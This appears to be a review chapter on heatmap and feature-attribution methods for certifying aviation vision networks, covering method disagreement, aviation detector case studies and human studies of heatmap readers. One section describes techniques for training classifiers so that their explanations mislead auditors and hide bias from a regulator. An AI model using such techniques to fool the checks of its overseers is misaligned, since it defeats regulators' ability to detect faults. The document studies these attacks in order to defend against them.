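For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign, and nearly all thought the raw scores from different methods could not be compared.

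Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. For example, one method might rank the threshold marking first, the runway edge second and the horizon third, with positive scores for all but the horizon. Another might rank the edge first, the marking second and the horizon third, with positive scores for all three. The last column shows how well LIME and KernelSHAP agreed on photographs in the study.

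| Measure | What it counts | Runway example | LIME and KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Top features that both methods share | 1 | 0.95 |
| Rank agreement | Shared top features in the same position | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| Sign agreement | Shared top features with the same sign | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Signed rank agreement | Shared top features with the same position and sign | 0 | 0.82 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orderings | 0.5 | 0.90 |
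| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 0.67 | 0.93 |

The choice of measure matters, since the same two runway explanations agree perfectly by one measure and not at all by another. The good results for LIME and KernelSHAP are less reassuring because both methods fit a linear function to the network's outputs and both used the same ready-made object outlines as superpixels. The rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score individual pixels, was 0.001. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position.

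In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners looked at pairs of explanations for a model that predicts reoffending and said which they would rely on. About a third cited the method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third chose the explanation that better matched their intuition, which selects for plausibility. Krishna and colleagues report that 86 per cent of responses about everyday work described either a personal rule of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements, but this represents only 12 of 14 people.

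Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that when two explanations conflict, it is usually a mistake to ask which one is correct, because the methods make different assumptions, as they did for the two-cue runway network. An applicant must therefore say what each method was supposed to measure before dismissing a disagreement as error.

### Networks trained to look right

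A developer can also change the network to make its heatmaps look better. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) further trained three image classifiers, rewarding misleading heatmaps as well as correct answers. In one version, the heatmaps highlighted the border of the picture regardless of where the object was. This succeeded for Grad-CAM on 82 to 97 per cent of 10,000 new photographs, depending on the classifier. Across all the versions, accuracy fell by about two percentage points. Grad-CAM had passed the randomisation tests, so passing them does not protect a method against this kind of manipulation.

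The classifiers were still using the object. Heo and colleagues tested one manipulated network by altering parts of the image in order of importance, as ranked by a heatmap. Using the manipulated network's own heatmap changed the output less than altering parts in random order. Using the original network's heatmap changed the output about as much as it had before the manipulation. A deletion test could therefore expose this kind of manipulation.

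LIME and SHAP explain a model mostly from its responses to artificially altered inputs. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploited this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* by building classifiers that decided purely on race or gender for real people but behaved harmlessly on altered inputs. They report that neither method flagged race or gender as important for any test case. A deletion test might not help much, because it also relies on altered inputs. These experiments used tables of personal data, but a landing network could have a similar fault by accident if it relies on a hillside in real images and responds differently to images with grey patches.

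Both papers describe a hypothetical developer who hides a bias from a regulator. An aviation authority can inspect the training records and code, which makes such deception riskier, but developers can also shape explanations for legitimate reasons. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that different explanation methods agree, which lets the developer control how much they disagree. If an applicant trained a landing network this way, agreement between its heatmaps would partly reflect the training target and would be weaker evidence about what the network uses.

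### Choosing what the regulator sees

An applicant can get a reassuring result by trying different attribution methods and settings, without changing the network. Suppose a landing network relies on a hillside, and any one combination of method and settings has a 10 per cent chance of producing heatmaps that don't show this. An engineer who tries five methods with four baselines each has 20 combinations. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one combination would miss the hillside would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. In practice the results are correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 10 per cent.

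This can happen without dishonesty, because confirmation bias could lead an engineer to believe that the first 19 combinations had poor settings. Choosing which approaches to show has the same effect. Tool qualification would not prevent it, because all 20 programs may be calculating their scores correctly.

### Smoothing and robust training

Smoothing makes heatmaps less sensitive to small changes in the image. SmoothGrad averages the maps of noisy copies. Dombrowski and colleagues instead replaced each ReLU in the network, when computing the heatmap only, with a rounded version called softplus:

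softplus(*z*) = (1/*β*) log(1 + e^(*βz*))

A smaller *β* gives a rounder curve. They proved that the largest possible change in a gradient map is proportional to *β*. In their experiments, lowering *β* recovered the original maps of manipulated images, and attacks aimed directly at the smoothed maps were much less successful. The method needs one pass through the network, while SmoothGrad needs 10 to 50.

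Smoothing means that the heatmap describes a slightly different network. The function max(*m*, *h*) equals *h* + ReLU(*m* − *h*). With *β* = 1, close to the value that Dombrowski and colleagues recommend, the smoothed gradient gives the marking and the hillside about half the credit each when *m* and *h* are nearly equal, and noise hardly changes this. But when *m* is 0.9 and *h* is 0.1, it still gives the hillside 0.31, although the real network would not respond to a small change in the hillside. Engineers would have to check that the smoothed network still predicts the same runway corners.

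SmoothGrad's explanations were also harder to distort by manipulating the network. Heo and colleagues had to give up about ten percentage points of top-five accuracy to make them convincingly misleading, compared with about one point for the other methods. However, Kindermans and colleagues found that if the method SmoothGrad averages is sensitive to pixel encoding, SmoothGrad is too.

The best guarantees so far come from Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*. They make heatmaps for 100 noisy copies of an image and record which pixels are in the top group, such as the top 30 per cent, in each. If a pixel is inside the group often enough, or outside it often enough, they can guarantee with 99.9 per cent confidence that no sufficiently small change to the image would alter that status in the combined map. They tested 12 methods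 on five classifiers. At the level of individual pixels, they could certify almost nothing for gradients, guided backpropagation or integrated gradients. Layer-wise relevance propagation and RISE, which covers random parts of the image as D-RISE does, did best.

The "sufficiently small" change covered by the standard guarantee is at most 0.10 in total, measured as the square root of the summed squares over all pixel values. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly over a 224-pixel colour image, each value moves by less than a tenth of one 8-bit brightness level. The random noise used by Ghorbani and colleagues was over 100 times larger. Anani and colleagues also found that gradient maps taken from a network's last layer were among the most stable but located objects no better than chance, so a heatmap may be certified as stable and still consistently highlight the wrong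 part of the image.

Developers can also train the network to give more stable explanations. Anani and colleagues cite several methods that do this in experiments, but without guarantees. Training a network to resist altered images doesn't prevent manipulation of its weights, since Heo and colleagues misled Grad-CAM on a network trained that way too. Engineers also can't assume that stability carries over to a new design. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites work on chest X-rays in which heatmaps reproduced poorly across network architectures.

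### Fixing the plan before seeing the results

The direct remedy for selective reporting is to agree on the procedure beforehand. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for research papers, centred on the choices that define an attribution, such as the baseline and the way of altering inputs. A certification plan should also name the output to explain, the number of samples, the random seeds, the rule for selecting approaches and the result that would count as a failure. Cima and colleagues similarly advise setting precise requirements in advance.

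If the plan is fixed too early, a developer who knows the method can train the network to satisfy it. The regulator could reduce this risk by agreeing a list of acceptable methods, then choosing one, along with the images and seeds, after the developer has frozen the weights. Experiments by Heo and colleagues suggest that this would catch some manipulation but not all. When they targeted Grad-CAM, the manipulation also made layer-wise relevance propagation misleading on between 0.4 and 66 per cent of images, depending on the network and the type of manipulation.

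Independent reruns are the other safeguard. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) examines what they can detect when explanations describe a small change to an input that would alter the decision. Even an auditor with all the code and seeds can confirm only that the stated procedure gives the stated result, not that the provider tried nothing else. In the paper's simulations, a provider hid explanations involving sensitive attributes such as sex. Quality scores did little to expose this, because changing the random seed often affected them more than hiding the explanations did. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the explanations that avoided sensitive attributes scored better on average for simplicity than the unrestricted ones.

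Hinns and colleagues recommend seeds declared in advance, full disclosure of settings and computing budgets, and standards set by regulators for each field. They did not test these measures on heatmaps, but the same reasoning applies to any explanation that offers many choices. A small audit can also miss violations. In one of their examples, the provider departed from the stated rule in eight of the first 100 cases but in none of the first ten. At that rate, a random sample of ten would miss the problem 43 per cent of the time, and an auditor would need 36 cases for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation.

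## Attribution applied to aviation networks

In CoDANN II, Cima and colleagues applied attribution to Daedalean's visual traffic detector, which can advise a pilot or serve an autonomous aircraft. If the detector stops detecting traffic without warning while another aircraft poses a threat, CoDANN II classes the failure as hazardous when the detector is advising a pilot and catastrophic when it is serving an autonomous aircraft. A false detection can also be catastrophic on an autonomous aircraft, because it could trigger a command to pitch down close to the ground.

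What they want from an explanation depends on whether the detector was right:

| Outcome | What the explanation should show |
|---|---|
| Aircraft present and detected | That the aircraft itself, not its surroundings, mostly triggered the detection |
| False alarm | Which parts of the image triggered it, and whether the error is systematic |
| Aircraft missed | Why the network did not detect it |
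| No aircraft and no detection | Where confidence came closest to the threshold, and that images which activate the network similarly contain no detections either |

Many methods address only the first two rows, although a missed aircraft may be the more dangerous error. Cima and colleagues also think a missed aircraft is harder to explain. An enlarged picture of the aircraft is enough to justify a detection, and they suggest showing this to pilots. Nothing comparable can justify the absence of a detection.

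### Correct detections

Cima and colleagues explained one correct detection by sliding a rectangle of the image's average colour over a picture of a helicopter and mapping how far the helicopter probability fell. The three probabilities printed beside the map are 1.00, 0.91 and 0.99. If 0.91 is close to the lowest value, the brightest part of the map represents a fall of only nine percentage points, and no single patch was essential. That could be reassuring, because the detector would still find a partly hidden helicopter, but it could also mean that something else in the image was enough on its own, as with the two-cue runway network. The colours alone do not show the size of the effect, so a certifier would also need the numbers.

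The blur maps that Balduzzi and colleagues made for the FAA and Daedalean landing report are a form of attribution similar to occlusion. Each score measures how the network responds to blurring part of the image, so the map necessarily depends on the network's weights. Like occlusion, blurring can understate a cue's importance when other cues carry the same information. It may also leave a large feature, such as a hillside, recognisable.

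Two studies of vehicles photographed from the air tried other methods. In the student project hosted by DLR, Ben Hassine trained the detector YOLOv11l on EAGLE, a set of 748 large aerial photographs with about 216,000 labelled vehicles. The heatmaps often highlighted shadows, which are a reasonable cue in sunshine but disappear under cloud. Engineers could check whether detection suffers under cloud by sorting the test images by weather and comparing the detection rates, without more heatmaps.

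Hogan adapted Grad-CAM to the detector YOLOv5, using drone images from the public VisDrone dataset and road scenes filmed from a car. In one road scene, the map for traffic lights was bright across the top of the image, with a distinct boundary about 220 pixels down. Traffic lights in the dataset appear almost exclusively in that part of the image. Hogan suggests that such maps could help investigators who have no access to the training data infer what it contained.

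The map may also have revealed a shortcut. A network that has learned where traffic lights usually appear could miss one lower down, and a landing network could similarly learn that the runway is usually near the middle of the picture. But Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed that Grad-CAM also highlights areas a network doesn't use, so the map alone can't establish that the network has learned a shortcut. An engineer could test for one by pasting a traffic light lower in the image, or cropping an approach image so that the runway is off to one side, and checking whether the detector still finds the light or runway.

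### False alarms

The best example in CoDANN II came from an internal demonstration of an aircraft detector that labelled a traffic cone as a helicopter. The network's training images included the Robinson R66, whose rotor rests on a tapering part that looks rather like a cone, and Cima and colleagues suggest that this resemblance explains the error. Their traffic system would limit the harm from this error because it suppresses alerts below 300 feet, where objects on the ground could trigger them.

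Cima and colleagues describe a detector that consistently mistook cones for helicopters. They present this as the kind of unexpected relationship that explanation methods can identify, but they don't name a method that identified it. In their later analysis of the detector, they write only that finding images with similar activations "could have helped" to understand the error. Someone who knew the training images could have guessed the cause from a screenshot.

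A heatmap would probably not have helped much. It would presumably have highlighted the cone, which an engineer could already see inside the predicted box, and it could not have shown that the network had learned the shape from R66 images. The search for similar images suits this question better because it connects the error with the training data. An engineer could then test the idea by painting out the rotor support in pictures of the R66 and measuring how much the network's confidence fell. If it hardly fell, the resemblance would be a weaker explanation.

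Ben Hassine interprets several false alarms in a similar way. The maps highlighted white areas and shadows, which resemble parts of white trucks. Ben Hassine recommends training on more objects with such features but does not report retraining the detector, so it is unclear whether the added training data would reduce the errors.

### Missed objects

Ben Hassine used D-RISE to explain why the detector had scored some vehicles below its confidence threshold of 0.25 and so missed them. The maps suggested that buildings in front of the vehicles were lowering the score. When Ben Hassine covered one of these buildings with black pixels, the detector found the vehicle with a confidence of 0.51.

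In another image, the detector found a long truck, but in the map the truck's rear appeared to count against the detection. Covering the rear produced a smaller box with a much higher confidence. Ben Hassine concludes that the detector had learned mostly from shorter trucks and needs more long ones in its training data.

These edits are the most persuasive evidence in the study, because they would still be evidence even if D-RISE were unfaithful. But each edit was made to only one image, and neither has a control in which a black patch of the same size covers something else. The patch over the building also changed the contrast around the vehicle, which alone might have raised the confidence. Repeating the edit on fifty missed vehicles, with patches of several colours and in several places, would distinguish the effect of hiding the building from the effect of changing the contrast, and would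 show how many of the misses had the same cause.

The colours in these maps are easy to misread. The software colours the highest score in each map dark red and the lowest dark blue. For a confident detection, dark blue usually marks regions that had almost no effect. For a missed or doubtful object, it can mark regions that reduced the score, while regions with no effect appear green. A reviewer of an unlabelled approach map could therefore mistake a patch of ground that reduced the score for an irrelevant one, or the reverse. Fixing the midpoint of the colour scale at zero would prevent this for methods in which a zero score means no effect. It would not work for D-RISE, which gives even irrelevant regions a positive score.

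### A marker on every car

Hogan ran the most informative test of an attribution method on images from uncrewed aircraft, using Hogan's own version of KernelSHAP for detectors. This version scores superpixels only within the predicted box enlarged by 50 per cent, because small objects would otherwise need far too many superpixels and distant regions probably contribute little.

Assuming that only pixels in or near the object's box matter would be risky for a landing network. A hillside well outside the runway's box would never receive a score, however much the network relied on it, so the map could never reveal that reliance. The assumption is more reasonable for vehicles seen from a drone, though the missed vehicles in Ben Hassine's work suggest that the surroundings can matter there too.

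Hogan placed an artificial marker at the centre of every car in the VisDrone training images, then trained one YOLOv5 network on the marked images and a control network, with the same settings, on the unmarked originals. In one example with a marked car, the marker had a strongly positive score in the first network's attribution map. In the control network's map, the marker had a slightly negative score, and the positive scores were spread over the front bumper and roof.

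Without the marker, the first network classified the same car as a van. Hogan then used the method to explain the correct answer, "car", instead of the network's answer, and the map highlighted the place where the marker would have been. This is a partial exception to the rule that a heatmap cannot highlight a feature missing from the image. The method presumably worked here because the marker always sat in the middle of the box. A missing hillside has no fixed position relative to the runway and usually lies outside the area this method examines.

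In another example, Hogan put the marker on a bus, and the network classified the bus as a car. The map for "bus" showed that the marker counted against the correct answer. A developer seeing this map would have a good idea of what to remove from the image next.

Hogan then measured how often the highest-scoring superpixel matched the marker, using a random tenth of the VisDrone test images to save computing time. A match required an overlap (IoU) of at least 0.5. The method succeeded for 70 per cent of medium and large boxes, but only 52 per cent of boxes less than 27 pixels across. It could do worse on a distant runway less than ten pixels wide.

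Even these figures probably overstate how well the method works. The superpixel algorithm groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour, so an artificial marker may well get a superpixel of its own, whereas haze or a change in lighting never would. Hogan also knew what the shortcut was. The test used only the network trained on marked cars, so it gives a detection rate but no false-alarm rate. An engineer would need both to work out how much a clean map lowers the chance of a shortcut.

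A simpler measure gave more impressive results. The highest point of the map fell inside the predicted box 98 per cent of the time, inside the human-drawn box 75 per cent, and on the marker 92 per cent. But the method assigns scores only within the predicted box enlarged by 50 per cent. A random point in that area would land in the predicted box 44 per cent of the time if the enlargement applies to each side, or 67 per cent if it applies to the area. The marker result is more meaningful because the marker is a much smaller target.

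### Checks on the maps themselves

For the traffic detector, Cima and colleagues list four properties that engineers might require of a saliency method, though they set no pass marks for heatmaps. The method's maps should change when the network is untrained and when the training labels are scrambled. The method should not use the correct answer, explicitly or implicitly. Its maps should also be suitable for the datasets, for instance brightest around the objects and darkest elsewhere.

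The first two properties correspond to the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues. The other two conflict with Cima and colleagues' aims for the maps. Explaining a missed aircraft with D-RISE requires someone to enter its true position, which a strict reading of the third property would forbid. The fourth property requires plausibility, so engineers could reject a faithful method because it correctly shows that a network relies on the surroundings. This requirement makes sense only for a network already known to use the object, such as one trained on synthetic images with uninformative backgrounds.

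Hogan ran a version of the first test on Grad-CAM, randomising YOLOv5's convolutional layers in turn from the image towards the output and comparing the maps for "car" by eye. The maps changed noticeably once the first few layers were random, and Hogan counted this as a pass. However, randomising the first layers also corrupts the input to the later layers, which turn features into boxes, so the test does not establish that the maps depend on those later layers. Guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly change when only the last layers are random, might also pass a test in this order. Randomising the layers in both directions and reporting a rank correlation would have provided stronger evidence.

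Hogan's second check added noise to each VisDrone test image, with the most noise where the Grad-CAM map was brightest. About 38 per cent of the original boxes then had no match, and confidence in the remaining ones fell by an average of 78 per cent. The highlighted regions evidently matter to the detector, but the check did not compare these results with the effect of the same amount of noise placed elsewhere or spread evenly. A map that shaded every detected box might have done just as well, because heavy noise over a small vehicle would hide all of it, including whichever part the network used.

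A third check, on the road scenes, compared the highlighted region's shape with a human-drawn outline of the object. Grad-CAM's best average overlap was 0.36 on summer images and 0.37 on winter ones, and KernelSHAP scored considerably higher. Hogan noticed that the Grad-CAM maps shrank towards the middle of the object when YOLOv5 was confident, and attributed this to how the detector predicts the coordinates of each box's centre. If that is right, the overlap score penalised the maps for describing the network correctly. The score is useful for judging how readable a map is, but it gives little evidence of faithfulness.

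Hogan also evaluated KernelSHAP with deletion and insertion scores. The average deletion score was 0.167, where lower is better, and the average insertion score was 0.709, where higher is better. Both were worse for small boxes, at 0.181 and 0.659, than for large ones, at 0.153 and 0.742. Petsiuk and colleagues reported 0.044 and 0.562 for D-RISE, but on different images with larger objects, so the comparison does not show which method is more faithful.

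Hogan proposes another kind of check for a third method, DetDSHAP, which passes approximate Shapley values back through the detector. Engineers can also use these values to choose units to remove and make the network smaller. Hogan argues that if removing the low-scoring units does little harm, the method must be assigning causes correctly. Such a result supports the method's ranking of units inside the network, but it is weaker evidence about the pixels in a heatmap, since a method could identify idle units correctly and still assign the remaining credit to the wrong parts of the image.

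Ben Hassine calculated the insertion value minus the deletion value for three images. The comparison included D-CLOSE, which masks superpixels at several scales, and Ben Hassine's own modification of HiResCAM. The differences below are recalculated from the insertion and deletion values, because the printed differences for Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on the second image do not match those values.

| Method | First image | Second image | Third image |
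|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| HiResCAM | −0.17 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Modified HiResCAM | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| D-RISE | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| D-CLOSE | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.59 |

The modified method needs only one forward pass and a few backward passes. According to Ben Hassine, ordinary Grad-CAM does badly here because YOLOv11 predicts each box from a single cell of a feature map. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere in that map, which makes Grad-CAM's average over all the cells uninformative. Enlarging the map to the size of the photograph then puts the highlight in the wrong place.

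The modified method instead finds the few cells with non-zero scores, calculates which pixels influence each one, then smooths the results and adds them together. But even in an untrained convolutional network, a cell is influenced mostly by the pixels around it. The cell that predicts a vehicle's box lies over the vehicle, so the method would tend to produce a bright spot there anyway. Deleting that spot removes the vehicle, which earns the method a good score. A randomisation test, or a comparison with a plain blurred spot in the middle of each box, would show how much the method adds.

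The same approach can explain each part of a prediction separately. Ben Hassine presents attribution maps for the width and height of the predicted boxes, but only as pictures, without a score. Such maps would be useful in a landing system, where an error in the runway's apparent width becomes an error in the estimated distance.

| Detector and method | Randomisation test | Known-shortcut test | Deletion score | Other evidence |
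|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, occlusion (Cima and colleagues) | No | No | No | Picture only |
| Drone images, Grad-CAM (Hogan) | Yes, judged by eye | No | No | Noise guided by the map |
| Drone images, KernelSHAP (Hogan) | No | Yes | Yes | Position of the highest score |
| Aerial images, D-RISE (Ben Hassine) | No | No | Yes, three images | Regions covered in two images |
| Aerial images, D-CLOSE (Ben Hassine) | No | No | Yes, three images | None |
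| Aerial images, SODEx, a LIME-like method (Ben Hassine) | No | No | No | Pictures only |
| Aerial images, Grad-CAM and both versions of HiResCAM (Ben Hassine) | No | No | Yes, three images | None |

No method in the table went through all three tests. An applicant citing Hogan's work could not combine the randomisation result for Grad-CAM with the shortcut result for KernelSHAP, because the results concern different methods. The detectors also produce different outputs from a landing network, and none of these tests measures whether a map can reveal a two-pixel error.

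### What ordinary testing had missed

None of these studies clearly used a heatmap to discover a fault that ordinary testing had missed. Cima and colleagues learned of the traffic cone from the detector's output. Balduzzi and colleagues inferred from their landing network's errors, not from the blur maps, that it had memorised aspects of the training runways.

The effect of Hogan's planted marker was also visible in the loss curves before anyone drew a heatmap. The network trained on marked cars reached a lower training loss than the control network, but its loss on unmarked validation images rose as training continued. This warning was available only because Hogan had left the validation images unmarked. If they had carried the marker too, as the test photographs of horses carried the photographer's tag, the loss curves would have looked excellent and the heatmap could have been the first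 evidence of the problem. A better way to test attribution for certification would therefore be to plant the shortcut in the training, validation and test images, then ask reviewers who don't know about it to find it.

Sorting the errors by object size was more useful than any of Hogan's heatmaps. The detectors missed many objects less than 24 pixels across in the drone images. Hogan split each image into tiles so that the software no longer had to shrink it, and correct detections of these small objects rose by 179 per cent for YOLOv5 and 168 per cent for CenterNet. A table of errors against distance would be an equally easy first step for a runway detector.

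The maps were more useful when engineers already knew of an error and wanted to find its cause. Ben Hassine could have learned from a list of missed vehicles how often the detector failed, but probably not that a building beside the vehicle might be responsible. D-RISE suggested where to put the black patch. The maps of traffic lights and vehicle shadows also raise questions that average accuracy would not, although neither study answered them.

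An attribution method's speed affects how many images engineers can search. Hogan's version of Grad-CAM processed about five images a second, while the detector alone processed 39. At that rate, Grad-CAM would take about 17 hours to process 300,000 images, compared with 243 days for D-RISE. Engineers could reasonably use the fast method to pick out unusual cases and a slower one to examine them, provided the fast method does not systematically miss the fault in question.

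### Credit from regulators

None of these studies reports that a regulator accepted attribution as meeting a certification objective. EASA staff helped write CoDANN II, but its disclaimer rules out any expectation about future approvals. The landing report came from a joint research project with the FAA, but that project was not an approval either. An authority could have accepted such evidence in a project whose records are confidential, but applicants have no public precedent to cite.

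Part of the reason is that the rules and standards are still being written. Valentin and colleagues read EASA's guidance as requiring a way to show how a neural network represents its situation, but in May 2026 they still described the technical means of doing so as an open problem.

Some industry work on landing has concentrated on evidence other than attribution. *Trustworthy AI for Autonomous Vision-Based Landing* (Zouzou, 2025), a master's thesis written at Airbus, lists explainability as a certification constraint, but its chapters cover runway detection, pose estimation and conformal prediction. Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that here enlarges the predicted boxes so that they contain the true runway at a chosen rate. Engineers can check that rate by counting how many runways in the test images fall inside their boxes.

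## Studies of people reading heatmaps

A heatmap in a certification file matters only through the decisions people make after reading it. Even a faithful heatmap can fail to improve those decisions, or can make them worse. Researchers have studied how heatmaps affect decisions in thousands of people, very few of whom worked in aviation.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

In an encouraging early experiment from the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier learned to answer "wolf" whenever the bottom of the picture showed snow or a light background. The researchers showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate machine learning course. Eight answers were right, and the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without it. The students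 said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations for the same photographs.

| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The shortcut was very easy to spot because snow is visible and easy to name, the two errors already pointed to it, and 12 students had guessed it without help. The study had no control group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from being asked again. The students also never saw a sound classifier, so the experiment could not measure a false-alarm rate. Its results therefore cannot distinguish students who recognized the flaw from students who would have grown suspicious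 of any classifier after seeing any explanation.

### Predicting a network's answers

Someone who understands a network should be able to predict what it will do with a new image. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested this ability in 1,150 people recruited online. Each participant studied five images with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones, and did this three times. Most groups also saw attribution maps while studying. Nobody saw maps during the tests, so a map could help only by teaching the participant something about the network. A control group saw maps of whatever stood out in the picture, which a program had drawn without using the network.

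These are the average percentages of correct predictions over the three tests, where guessing would score 50:

| Task | No map | Map unrelated to the network | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves, with a network biased towards the background | 61.6 | 58.6 | 82.5 | 74.0 |
| Leaves from two plant families | 75.2 | 76.7 | 82.6 | 85.0 |
| Kit foxes and red foxes, with half the network's answers wrong | 59.9 | 56.1 | 53.7 | 55.6 |

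The husky result supports the finding of Ribeiro and colleagues, with a better design and a larger sample. But none of the six methods Colin and colleagues tried helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues think this is because a map shows where the network found its evidence but not what the evidence was. Learning that a network uses the ears doesn't help much if both kinds of fox have ears and the reader can't tell which ear shape indicates which fox. Reviewers of a landing network would have the same difficulty with a runway corner that is two pixels out of place.

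Colin and colleagues also found that some of the methods with the best deletion scores were the least useful to people. An applicant therefore can't cite a good deletion score as evidence that reviewers will understand the maps.

### Accepting or rejecting single answers

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, gave people a task closer to inspection. Their 320 lay participants saw a photograph, a classifier's answer and its confidence, and decided whether the answer was right. Depending on their group, they also saw a heatmap or the three most similar training images from the predicted class. One type of heatmap came from a program that highlights the most conspicuous object without using the classifier. Two thirds of the classifier's answers were wrong, half of those because the researchers had altered the image to fool it.

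| What participants saw besides the answer and its confidence | Correct decisions, everyday photographs | Correct decisions, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation (the smallest regions that preserve the answer) | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most conspicuous object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

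Grad-CAM made almost no difference, and on everyday photographs it was no better than a map unrelated to the classifier. Heatmaps did better when Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice. Accuracy on everyday photographs was then 84.8 per cent with confidence alone and up to 88.8 per cent with a heatmap. On dog breeds, heatmap users did worse than a rule that accepted every answer above a fixed confidence.

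Eleven machine-learning researchers repeated the task with everyday photographs. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68 per cent of the time, and the six who used similar images were right 77 per cent of the time. The gap is only suggestive with so few people, but it gives no sign that expertise makes up for the heatmap's weaknesses.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) measured how readily people believe an answer that comes with an explanation, in 19 studies of 50 participants each. In one, participants saw a bird photograph with a Grad-CAM map for the classifier's answer, but not the name of the species, and judged whether the answer was right. They accepted 72.4 per cent of the correct answers and 67.2 per cent of the wrong ones. At these rates, if a classifier were right 90 per cent of the time, learning that a participant had accepted an answer would raise the chance that it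 was correct to 90.7 per cent.

Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. But their study had no group without maps, so some participants may simply have been inclined to trust the computer.

### Approving or rejecting a whole network

A certifier has to judge a whole network rather than a single answer. In a user study that was part of their work on planted shortcuts, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Participants who saw no explanations gave the flawed classifier a median of 4. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave it a median of 3, even in the group that had been warned about possible shortcuts. The maps made participants less willing to recommend the flawed classifier but did not lead them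 to reject it.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* reports a similar experiment, in which participants failed to identify defective models from attributions and relied mainly on the models' predictions. Participants in the husky experiment may have done better partly because the predictions they saw included two revealing mistakes.

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 studies of people reading heatmaps. Of the 47 that compared heatmaps with no explanation, 55 per cent found a benefit, 30 per cent found harm and 70 per cent found no effect. (The figures overlap because one study can report several outcomes.) The evidence for heatmaps was most consistent when people were looking for bugs or biases, which is the use that matters most for certification. Heatmaps rarely helped people classify images themselves, and in one medical study they led experts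 to see disease in normal images.

Several studies from 2026 measure whether people find heatmaps convincing or legible. This is easier than measuring whether a reader would catch a bad network, which the ratings don't show. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated whether each map explained the decision sufficiently and whether it made them trust the answer. In *Disentangling Hallucinations*, 200 people named the object that a map seemed to highlight, then rated the map after learning the right answer.

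There is some reason to distrust such ratings altogether. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes experiments in which people treated the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. When the model was wrong, they performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) cites a randomised study of clinicians in which explanations did not offset the harm done by a systematically biased model, and says there is only thin evidence that heatmaps help readers notice errors.

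### Confirmation bias and the highlighted runway

*See What I Mean?* (2025) divides reading a heatmap into steps. The most prominent red region, which might be the runway in an approach image, draws the reader's attention. The reader interprets it using what they know about heatmaps, then combines that interpretation with their knowledge of the subject and the network to reach a conclusion.

The last step, in which the reviewer infers from the map what the network understands, is the risky one. The map shows only a set of high scores in one part of the picture. The reviewer knows much more about runways, such as how their sides converge with distance and what the threshold marking means, and can easily assume that the network uses those things too. If the reviewer then concludes that the network understands runways, that conclusion is based mostly on the reviewer's own knowledge.

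Other networks could have produced the same heatmap. One might respond to any long pale strip, including a motorway. Another might find the runway reliably but misjudge its far end by three pixels. A third might use only the horizon, since Grad-CAM can highlight parts of an image that a network cannot use. The reviewer would have to edit the image and run the network again to tell these networks apart.

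Knowing about the bias does little to prevent it. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, a 2024 study of maps that highlight words instead of pixels, calls it "explanation confirmation bias". The researchers admit that, before the study began, they themselves had judged a map to be good when it marked the words they would have marked.

Professional developers are also susceptible to the bias, which can set in before or after they find a fault. Müller reports that Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, found that developers who had spotted an apparent problem in a few examples stopped searching for others. An engineer who finds and fixes a landing network's reliance on a hillside might likewise stop before noticing that the network also relies on haze. CoDANN II's advice to set requirements in advance would help with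 both errors, provided the plan also specifies how many maps the engineer must examine after the first fault.

### What certification experts think

Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024), in *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, interviewed 15 specialists from Germany, Austria and Switzerland about their opinions of explanation methods in general, including SHAP and heatmaps. The interviews took place between January and March 2024. All 15 specialists worked on AI certification, explainable AI or both. Six had the top score for expertise in certification and five for expertise in explainable AI, but only one had the top score in both.

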